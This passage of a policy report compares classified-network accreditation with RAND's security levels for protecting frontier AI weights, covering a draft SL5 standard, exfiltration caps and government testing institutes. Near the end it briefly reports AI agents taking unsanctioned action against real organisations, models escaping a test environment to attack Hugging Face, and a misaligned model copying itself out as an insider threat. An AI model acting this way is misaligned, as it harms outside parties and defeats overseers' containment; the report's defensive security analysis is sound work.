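| No way to recover a lost key | Possibly the reverse |
| Running time that doesn't depend on the weights' values | Nothing specific to AI |

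Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification says, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. The running-time measure guards against timing attacks, in which an attacker times a model's answers and uses small differences to learn about its weights.

Under RAND's rule, losing the keys should mean losing the data forever, which conflicts with normal government practice. The High baseline in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes SC-12(1), which requires an agency to keep information available when users lose their keys. Agencies usually do this by keeping a spare key or a recovery procedure, and a spy could exploit either. An agency that rated its weights server low for availability could probably drop SC-12(1), but someone would first have to notice the conflict.

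Accreditation also leaves a gap at SL3, where even authorized staff may not read the weights directly unless they work on an isolated network. People who use a classified network generally need to open the files on it. A stand-alone system in a SCIF could meet RAND's isolated-network option if it had no outside connections and guards kept storage devices from going in or out. RAND would limit this direct access to 50 people. A TS/SCI network that links offices in several cities would not qualify, even though it might have the same accreditation.

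### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's benchmark into a standard that companies can build to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group brings together AI companies, chip providers, data center operators and national security leaders. It wants US AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. The institute says current best practice at frontier AI organizations falls short of SL5.

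Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026. They thank Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director who signed CNSS's 2022 instruction on choosing controls. Joyce helped them and knows the rules for classified systems well, though the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

The complete SL5 standard will build on IL6, the Defense Department's cloud tier for information up to Secret, and take its building requirements from ICD 705, the directive on SCIFs. Version 0.1 covers only additions that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. A Secret cloud and a SCIF are therefore the draft's starting point for SL5. However, the draft is an imperfect measure of the gap between a TS/SCI network and SL5, because IL6 is a Secret tier and intelligence systems have further rules.

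An SL5 site's network has no connection to the outside world and sits in "Red Zones", which are rooms built like SCIFs. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them.

Suppose a researcher at such a site has an idea for a new way to train a model further. The work might go like this:

1. The researcher writes the code on the wider SL5 network, where unreviewed experiments can run on confined machines that don't hold the weights.
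2. Once the code is ready, the organization tests it and signs it cryptographically.
3. The signed code runs inside the Weight Enclave. The researcher can't open an interactive session there to try things out.
4. The results come back through a link that limits the flow of data in hardware, so the code has to keep them short. It might, for example, strip out the working notes that a model writes before its answer.

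The hardware limit still works if every other defense has failed. An intruder who takes over the enclave undetected can send data through the link only at the permitted rate. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit protects the weights only while they are much larger than the results that people need to take out. If models shrink a lot, an organization will need another defense.

Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly. Anything too large for the limited link has to travel on encrypted drives or discs. This could rule out training one model across several sites, since the sites would normally exchange large updates constantly. The draft speculates that the sites might instead exchange updates on physical media, for example once a day.

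### Chips that don't trust their own server

The draft departs furthest from classified practice by requiring AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's computation, to keep the weights secret even from the server that contains the chips. A server normally has a general-purpose processor that manages the accelerators, and an attacker who controls that processor can often read the data on them.

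To protect the weights while they are in use, the accelerator needs secure storage for keys and a way to prove which software it is running. It decrypts the weights only after blocking the server from reading its memory, and it encrypts anything it sends to another accelerator. It also has to resist someone who opens the chip, since the weights are unencrypted inside it during a calculation.

The chips on sale in early 2026 didn't do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's processor, and that commercial designs don't aim to stop physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak data. The draft describes two possible defenses but leaves open whether they will be practical for AI companies' work.

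The manufacturer has to design these features in before production starts, so customers have to request them years in advance. A TS/SCI network with ordinary commercial accelerators would lack them, however good its guards and walls were.

### How many of the draft's controls the government already selects

The draft has 43 controls and enhancements. NIST's High baseline includes 21 of them and leaves out 22.

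| Family | In the draft | Also in NIST High | Examples that NIST High leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | 1 | Two-person approval, human review of transfers |
| Configuration management | 1 | 1 | None |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | 1 | None |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | 0 | Double-door entrances, control of stray signals |
| Program management | 1 | 0 | Insider threat programme |
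| Personnel security | 3 | 3 | None |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | 4 | Custom-built critical components |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | 5 | Varied suppliers, checks before acceptance |
| System and communications protection | 11 | 4 | Exfiltration prevention, hardware-enforced separation |
| System and information integrity | 5 | 2 | Protection of start-up software |
| **Total** | **43** | **21** | |

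Two of the 22 would not appear in any baseline. The insider threat programme applies to a whole organization, so baselines for individual systems don't include it, and the supplier inventory comes from a different NIST publication.

CNSS selects much the same controls as NIST, despite its concern with spies. Of the draft's first 12 controls, which run from access control to personnel screening, CNSS selects five for a system with a high confidentiality rating, the same five that NIST selects. It leaves out six and treats the remaining one, the insider threat programme, as organization-wide. Since CNSS builds on NIST's baselines, it probably also selects the other 16 controls in the draft that NIST selects, and it may add some that NIST doesn't.

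These counts understate the protections on a classified network. At least six of the 22 controls missing from NIST High concern matters that other rules cover on classified systems. Rules on links between networks can call for human review and for searches of outgoing files, a TEMPEST specialist considers stray signals, and an executive order requires insider threat programmes. Separate rules cover protected cables and devices in secure areas. Most of the remaining missing controls concern suppliers, chips, and keeping the weights apart from everything else.

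The counts also overstate the overlap, because the same control can require very different things in practice. CM-7(5), for example, requires an agency to allow only approved software, which could be a standard set of commercial programs. In a Weight Enclave, every piece of code must be signed and undergo testing suited to attacks by states. SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, is in FedRAMP High and therefore in IL6, but only the draft requires a physical limit on the rate of outgoing data.

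The 43 controls are also only part of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say many other controls are necessary, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. An agency that already had 21 of the 43 would not be halfway to SL5, because the accelerator features alone could take longer than everything else.

### Stricter in some places, weaker in others

The draft sets stricter requirements than the SCIF rules for data that travels between buildings. The SCIF rules require a protected distribution system, meaning a hardened conduit with alarms, only for cables that carry unencrypted data. The draft requires one for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if the data is encrypted. A spy would have to get into the conduit without setting off an alarm and then break the encryption.

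The draft also requires more shielding than the SCIF rules, which let a specialist decide how much a particular room needs. It requires radio shielding for Red Zones and a second layer around the racks that process the weights. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion, though a later version may lower this requirement. Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them.

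A private company that followed the draft would still be weaker than an agency in some respects, including staff vetting. The draft has applicants fill in a private version of the government's clearance form. But a company can check only the sources it can legally access, and it can't search intelligence agencies' files for an applicant's foreign contacts. The people with the most access are rechecked every 13 months, compared with every six months in RAND's SL3 benchmark. The draft adds close monitoring between checks, but leaves open how much is feasible under California and Illinois law.

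For links between sites, the government can use Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies for classified information. A company without government help would use commercial encryptors that meet at least Level 3 of the four-level federal standard. Using two in series, from different suppliers, makes up for some of the difference. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether that is enough, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state.

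A company would also approve its own building, with its chief security officer or site manager acting as the accrediting official. This probably gives little meaningful assurance, since that person answers to the executives who paid for the building. RAND is right that SL5 doesn't depend on a government certificate, but an outside inspector is still worth having.

### Fifty gigabytes a month

One of RAND's two options for storing weights at SL5 is a completely isolated network that lets out no more than 50 gigabytes a month, counting drives and paper as well as network links. For a one-terabyte model, the allowance over a year is:

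50 gigabytes × 12 = 600 gigabytes, or 60 percent of the model

| Limit | Allowance per year | Time to remove the full file (1 TB) | Time to remove a compressed copy (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 isolated network, 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4 cap on connections, 5 percent a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |

An OC5 operation lasts for years, so the monthly limit alone would not stop it from taking this model. The limit makes more sense for a larger model. For a 12-terabyte model, 50 gigabytes a month is 5 percent of the weights a year, the same as the SL4 cap. RAND expected models to grow substantially and may have had a larger one in mind.

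SL5 also includes every SL4 measure, so the tighter cap still applies to network connections. At most 50 of the 600 gigabytes could leave over the network, and the other 550 would have to leave on physical media. RAND expects such removals to be rare and wants several people to review and approve each one. It also limits each disc or drive to a hundredth of the weights' size, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. A thief would need to get ten full discs or drives past the reviewers to take a compressed copy.

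Human review works well for small transfers but not for 50 gigabytes, which is about 8 billion words of plain text. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 60 years to read it. If staff regularly used the whole allowance, reviewers would have to rely on software or trust. An owner of a one-terabyte model would do better to set a much lower monthly limit.

The draft standard avoids this problem by tying its limit to the size of the model, but it doesn't yet give a figure. It also leaves large transfers to physical media, so it too depends on the people who handle the drives. TS/SCI accreditation sets no cap, so even RAND's generous allowance would be an added requirement.

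### Objections to the comparison

An owner of weights needs to know how well a classified network would protect weights, even though nobody designed such networks for large AI clusters or for models that answer the public. Someone who runs one might call the comparison unfair for that reason. A TS/SCI network may protect intelligence reports about as well as anyone knows how, and special accelerators would do nothing for those reports. The designers of a SCIF for analysts also didn't have to plan for racks of accelerators that need a lot of power and cooling. Thiergart and colleagues think that ICD 705 may itself need an update for AI data centers.

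Neither approach helps with a public chatbot. The draft's network has no publicly accessible part, because the draft mainly addresses the case of a company whose models do AI research internally.

A better objection is that the government has advantages that don't appear on any checklist. Its spies may learn that a foreign service plans to steal a model, its investigators can watch and arrest the people involved, and it can use classified information to warn the owner. Someone who leaks classified material also risks prosecution under laws that don't protect a company's trade secrets. RAND expects organizations to need help from the national security community to reach SL5, which supports this objection, as do the draft's doubts about private vetting.

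This is a good reason to think that an agency could defend weights better than a company with the same equipment, but not a reason to skip the equipment. American counterintelligence was already at work when insiders took large collections of files from classified networks, and RAND defines OC5 attackers as having a state's infrastructure and access built up over decades. The agency's advantages also come from the government as a whole, so a network doesn't gain or lose them with its accreditation.

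Some of RAND's experts believed that no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, no system reaches SL5, including one with TS/SCI accreditation. The draft requires outside data to wait in a separate area while software and people check it for content designed to corrupt a model, but acknowledges that the best checks available are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It also treats a misaligned AI model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out, but leaves specific defenses to a later version.

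The extra measures are still worthwhile. A strict output limit, for example, helps even an owner who expects a break-in. An intruder could steal a whole model in an afternoon from a network without a limit, but a strict one might stretch the theft to years and give the defenders that long to notice.

### Nevo's plan for a national effort

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the government develop the tools still missing for SL5. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work over two to three years. The aim is to have the tools ready in case the country decides it needs them, without requiring every AI company to use them at once.

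Nevo doubts that companies will do this by themselves. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. The plan therefore gives much of the work to agencies:

- **Software:** the NSA would help companies examine their code for weaknesses, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would make formal verification easier for non-specialists.
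- **Hardware:** the government would share some of its technology against tampering and stray signals, and pay for research on more secure AI chips.
- **Staff:** CISA and DCSA would design a screening process for AI workers. This might need changes to employment law, for which Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent.
- **Counterintelligence:** intelligence agencies would report regularly on threats to AI systems and speed up clearances for key people in industry.

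Nevo wants a study of possible buildings, including whether existing government facilities could be converted. The Defense or Energy Department would then set up small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model that proved, after training, too dangerous to leave where it was. Full-scale centers would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, as the Energy Department's national laboratories are. Nevo estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown.

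Starting with pilots is sensible because many of the open questions are about whether the designs work in practice. The quarterly tests may be the most useful part of the plan. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using zero-days, break-ins, deception and real employees' credentials. If an accredited network withstood these attacks, that would be much better evidence of its security than the accreditation itself. It still wouldn't prove that the network meets SL5, since a quarterly exercise lasts three months at most and an OC5 operation can go on for years.

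## What a government testing institute holding frontier weights would need

Two governments run institutes that test frontier models before release, and either could end up holding a copy of the weights. How well an institute could protect a copy depends on what developers give it and where it runs the model.

### What the institutes receive

The US institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when its name changed after a presidential order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. Most of its published work carries the older name.

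In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the developers that let CAISI test models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST did not say whether CAISI gets the weights or only queries the model on the developer's machines. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the administration disclosed no details of the agreements.

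Evaluators distinguish three kinds of access to a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, defines them. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. White-box access includes the weights, architecture and training data. The study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and leaves out government regulators, but the terms apply to both.

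The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access to their models before deployment, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. "Access" could again mean any of the three. FISMA and the US classification rules don't apply to a British institute, so a developer that lends a model to both governments has to assess two sets of security rules.

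CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so FISMA governs its ordinary systems. NIST's announcement gave no impact level for them. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the center to lead unclassified evaluations. Any classified testing therefore probably happens on another agency's systems, under the rules for national security systems.

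### Thirty days of early access

On June 2, 2026, the president ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The release to partners may come well before the public release.

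The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, using a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the framework's design and must consult NIST, among others. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it creates no licensing requirement.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements but does not specify a tier. A legal analysis on Mondaq noted that the order left safeguards for model weights to be settled later. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

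Most public information about the security terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), models would be kept in "high-security environments" during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. The framework excludes open models, and officials encouraged companies to share nearly finished versions. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that the final text has no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models. Officials had shown companies that text at a meeting but didn't let anyone photograph it, so the participants are partly working from memory.

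These terms are too vague to place on RAND's scale. A "high-security environment" could be a FISMA High server room, a SCIF or the developer's own data center. The terms also leave unclear whose employees face limits. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) interprets the limits as including the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework would reduce the number of people who could steal the model, both at the company and in government. The logs would help investigators after a theft but wouldn't prevent it.

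### Testing through the developer's interface

If an institute only sends questions to a model, the weights stay with the developer, and their security depends entirely on the developer. The institute's own accreditation doesn't affect which attackers could steal them.

The institute has to protect its login keys, which may give access to a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Someone who stole them could get help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Hurel and colleagues' seven categories of risk include stolen credentials, persistent access, and the reconstruction of a model's capabilities. These are serious problems, but the developer can cancel a stolen key and limit the number of queries.

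This arrangement is the fastest and cheapest of the three. Testing can start as soon as the developer opens an account, the developer's engineers can fix faults, and the institute doesn't need its own accelerators.

The drawback is that the developer may see the institute's questions. An institute can't send classified questions about nerve agents to an ordinary commercial service, and it has to trust that it is testing the model the developer plans to release. Software that keeps each side's secrets from the other might help. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on ways to analyse data without copying it.

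### Weights on the institute's own FISMA High system

An institute with its own copy of the weights can retrain the model, examine its internals and ask it questions that the developer never sees. It also becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal the model.

The institute's copy of the weights would have roughly SL2 protection under the unmodified High baseline. That should stop most opportunistic professionals, but not a criminal syndicate, a dishonest evaluator or a foreign intelligence service. The institute could reach SL3 by adding a restricted interface, a second independent layer, an insider threat programme and the other missing measures.

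A testing institute would find one of the SL4 measures easier than a chatbot company would. Suppose it holds a one-terabyte model for 30 days and caps outgoing data at 5 percent a year of the compressed size, or 5 gigabytes a year. It could then send out:

5 gigabytes × 30 ÷ 365 = about 0.4 gigabytes

The cap on data leaving the system would allow roughly 66 million words. That is too little for a public service but ample for a few dozen evaluators, especially if they score the answers inside the system and take out only the scores. A thief who used the whole allowance would get 0.4 percent of a compressed copy of the weights. The institute would have to delete the weights when the test ended. The cap would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

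The institute also has to contain the model it is testing. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". CEPA describes how OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Neither account involves stolen weights, but a model given hacking tools on the network that stores its weights could attack that network, so the test machines should be kept off it.

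An institute that began its authorization paperwork when a model arrived could easily spend the whole 30-day window on it. It would need a standing system with an authorization to operate (ATO) that covers one model after another. A standing system would also help attackers, who could break in months before a model they wanted arrived.

Money is a bigger obstacle. CAISI has about $15 million a year, according to IFP, a think tank that estimates it would need at least $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000. At that rate, the security team of about 100 people in RAND's SL4 benchmark would cost:

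100 × $350,000 = $35 million a year

This is more than twice CAISI's budget. RAND had whole AI companies in mind, so an institute with one isolated system might need far fewer people, or could borrow them from another agency. Still, IFP's $84 million includes no separate item for a secure facility and only about $6 million for computing. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, a figure prepared before the most capable models of spring 2026 came out.

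The UK institute receives a much larger share of its government's budget than its US counterpart does. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation to match the UK's share. A budget of roughly that size could pay for serious security.

### Weights in a Top Secret facility

The strongest realistic arrangement is a stand-alone machine in a SCIF, run like RAND's isolated network and open to a short list of cleared users. Criminals would have little chance of stealing the weights, and many ordinary state operations (OC4) would probably fail. An OC5 operation might well succeed by recruiting a user or tampering with the hardware before delivery. Most of the protection would come from the machine's isolation and the small number of users, not from the accreditation.

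Evaluators could at last use classified questions. They would give up a good deal of speed for it:

- Every evaluator needs a clearance, which normally requires US citizenship, so the institute can't bring in a specialist for a single 30-day test.
- Test software changes often, and each new version has to pass the checks for files entering the network.
- Results need a classification review before anyone outside can read them.
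- The developer's engineers can't log in to fix a fault. They need clearances and have to travel to the site.

CAISI would probably do best to use another agency's facility. Specialists from across government already take part in its evaluations through the TRAINS task force, and the NSA has rooms, guards and cleared staff. CAISI would then depend on its host's schedule and on risk decisions made by an official outside CAISI.

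Many tests don't need a secure machine. An institute could run most of them through the developer's interface and reserve the machine for classified questions or work on the weights themselves.

### The least protected copy

A thief needs only one copy, and lending the weights to an institute adds another place to steal them from. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a thief gets the model is:

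1 − (1 − chance at the developer) × (1 − chance at the institute)

The percentages below are invented to show the effect.

| Chance of theft at the developer | Chance of theft at the institute | Chance that the model is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No copy | 30% |
| 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| 30% | 1% | 30.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

Cutting the institute's theft risk from 5 percent to 1 percent lowers the total risk by less than three percentage points, while cutting the developer's from 30 percent to 10 percent lowers it by 19. Even perfect security at the institute couldn't bring the total below the developer's 30 percent. A capable attacker also looks for the copy that is easiest to steal, so in practice the model is only as secure as its least protected copy. If the developer is at SL2, the model stays at SL2 even if the government facility is at SL5.

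This is a good argument against spending tens of millions of dollars on a secure government facility while the weights are easier to steal from developers. But if a developer's security is good, an institute with weak security becomes the easiest target, and developers would have good reason to stop lending it weights. An institute that asks for weights should therefore find out how well the developer protects them and protect them at least as well.

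The argument does not apply when the institute's copy differs from the developer's, as it would if evaluators had retrained it to be better at designing pathogens. A thief could get that version only from the institute, so only the institute's security would protect it. The same is true of classified test questions and results.

### NIST's overlays and the laws around them

NIST's control overlays are the closest thing to an official AI tier. The outline issued in January by NIST (2026) assumes that an AI system is rated moderate impact and already has the moderate baseline in place, but a server holding unreleased frontier weights should rate high. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and said it would revisit it. An agency can also apply an overlay on top of the high baseline.

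The outline covers predictive AI. Its two examples are software that forecasts when machines will break down and software that screens job applicants. Even so, its sample controls include SC-7(10), a control on preventing exfiltration that isn't in NIST's High baseline. NIST picks the controls by matching them to a list of attacks on AI systems, so the overlays, like the baselines, don't specify which attackers a system should withstand.

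A later volume, on security controls for AI developers, matters more for frontier weights. NIST planned to publish the first drafts in the series by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still contained only the January outline.

In Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it acquires. The requirements must address risks including theft and insider threats, and build on existing schemes such as CMMC. The suspension of CMMC's next phase probably makes that harder. The requirements wouldn't bind CAISI or developers that don't sell to the military.

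RAND has studied how other industries enforce security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven US regimes, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes that worked had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for failure. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security had more gaps. They then compared four approaches for AI developers:

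| Approach | Developers covered | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by a government body under a new law | All that build high-risk models | High | High |
| An AI extension of FedRAMP | Those that want federal customers | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Those that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Those that cooperate | Low | Low |

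Only the enforced standards would be explicitly designed to stop state attackers. Under them, a new institute in the Commerce Department would assign developers to tiers by risk, inspect them in person, and have the government try to break in. CAISI is in the same department but works through voluntary agreements. An extension of FedRAMP would be easier to set up, but developers could stay out if the requirements were too demanding. It could also leave out copies of the weights that never handle agency data, unless it changed how FedRAMP draws boundaries.

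### A new tier or the existing ones

The main reason to create a new tier is that no current one includes the measures that make weights hard to steal, such as a cap on outgoing data or a ban on reading the weight file. Developers would learn far more from a tier that included these measures and named the attacker it was meant to stop than they do from an ATO. Institutes also wouldn't have to argue each case from scratch. IFP wants CAISI to help write standards for secure government data centers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want voluntary NIST frameworks that protect AI systems throughout their development. Banerjee and Aarne focus on secret tampering, which a new tier could cover but RAND's levels for theft don't.

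One argument for keeping the existing tiers is that NIST's catalogue already contains most of the missing controls. An institute could add two-person approval, one-way transfer and exfiltration tests to a High system now, without a new law. A new tier also wouldn't fix poor implementation. All eight high-impact systems that GAO tested in 2016 fell short on controls they were already supposed to have, and a stricter tier would add more controls that agencies might not implement. Some of the hardware needed for the highest security level isn't commercially available, so nobody could meet a standard that required it.

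The existing tiers are probably enough for an institute with one secure system. It needs a strict security plan and skilled people to test the system by attacking it, and a new tier would add little to either. Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from the intelligence agencies test AI companies' infrastructure, and the same teams could test the institute's.

The case for a new tier is stronger for developers, because they hold most of the copies and no federal tier applies to weights they keep for their own business. NIST could partly meet that need by basing its volume for developers on the High baseline and setting the values that the baseline leaves blank, including how much data may leave in a year, but developers would not have to follow it.
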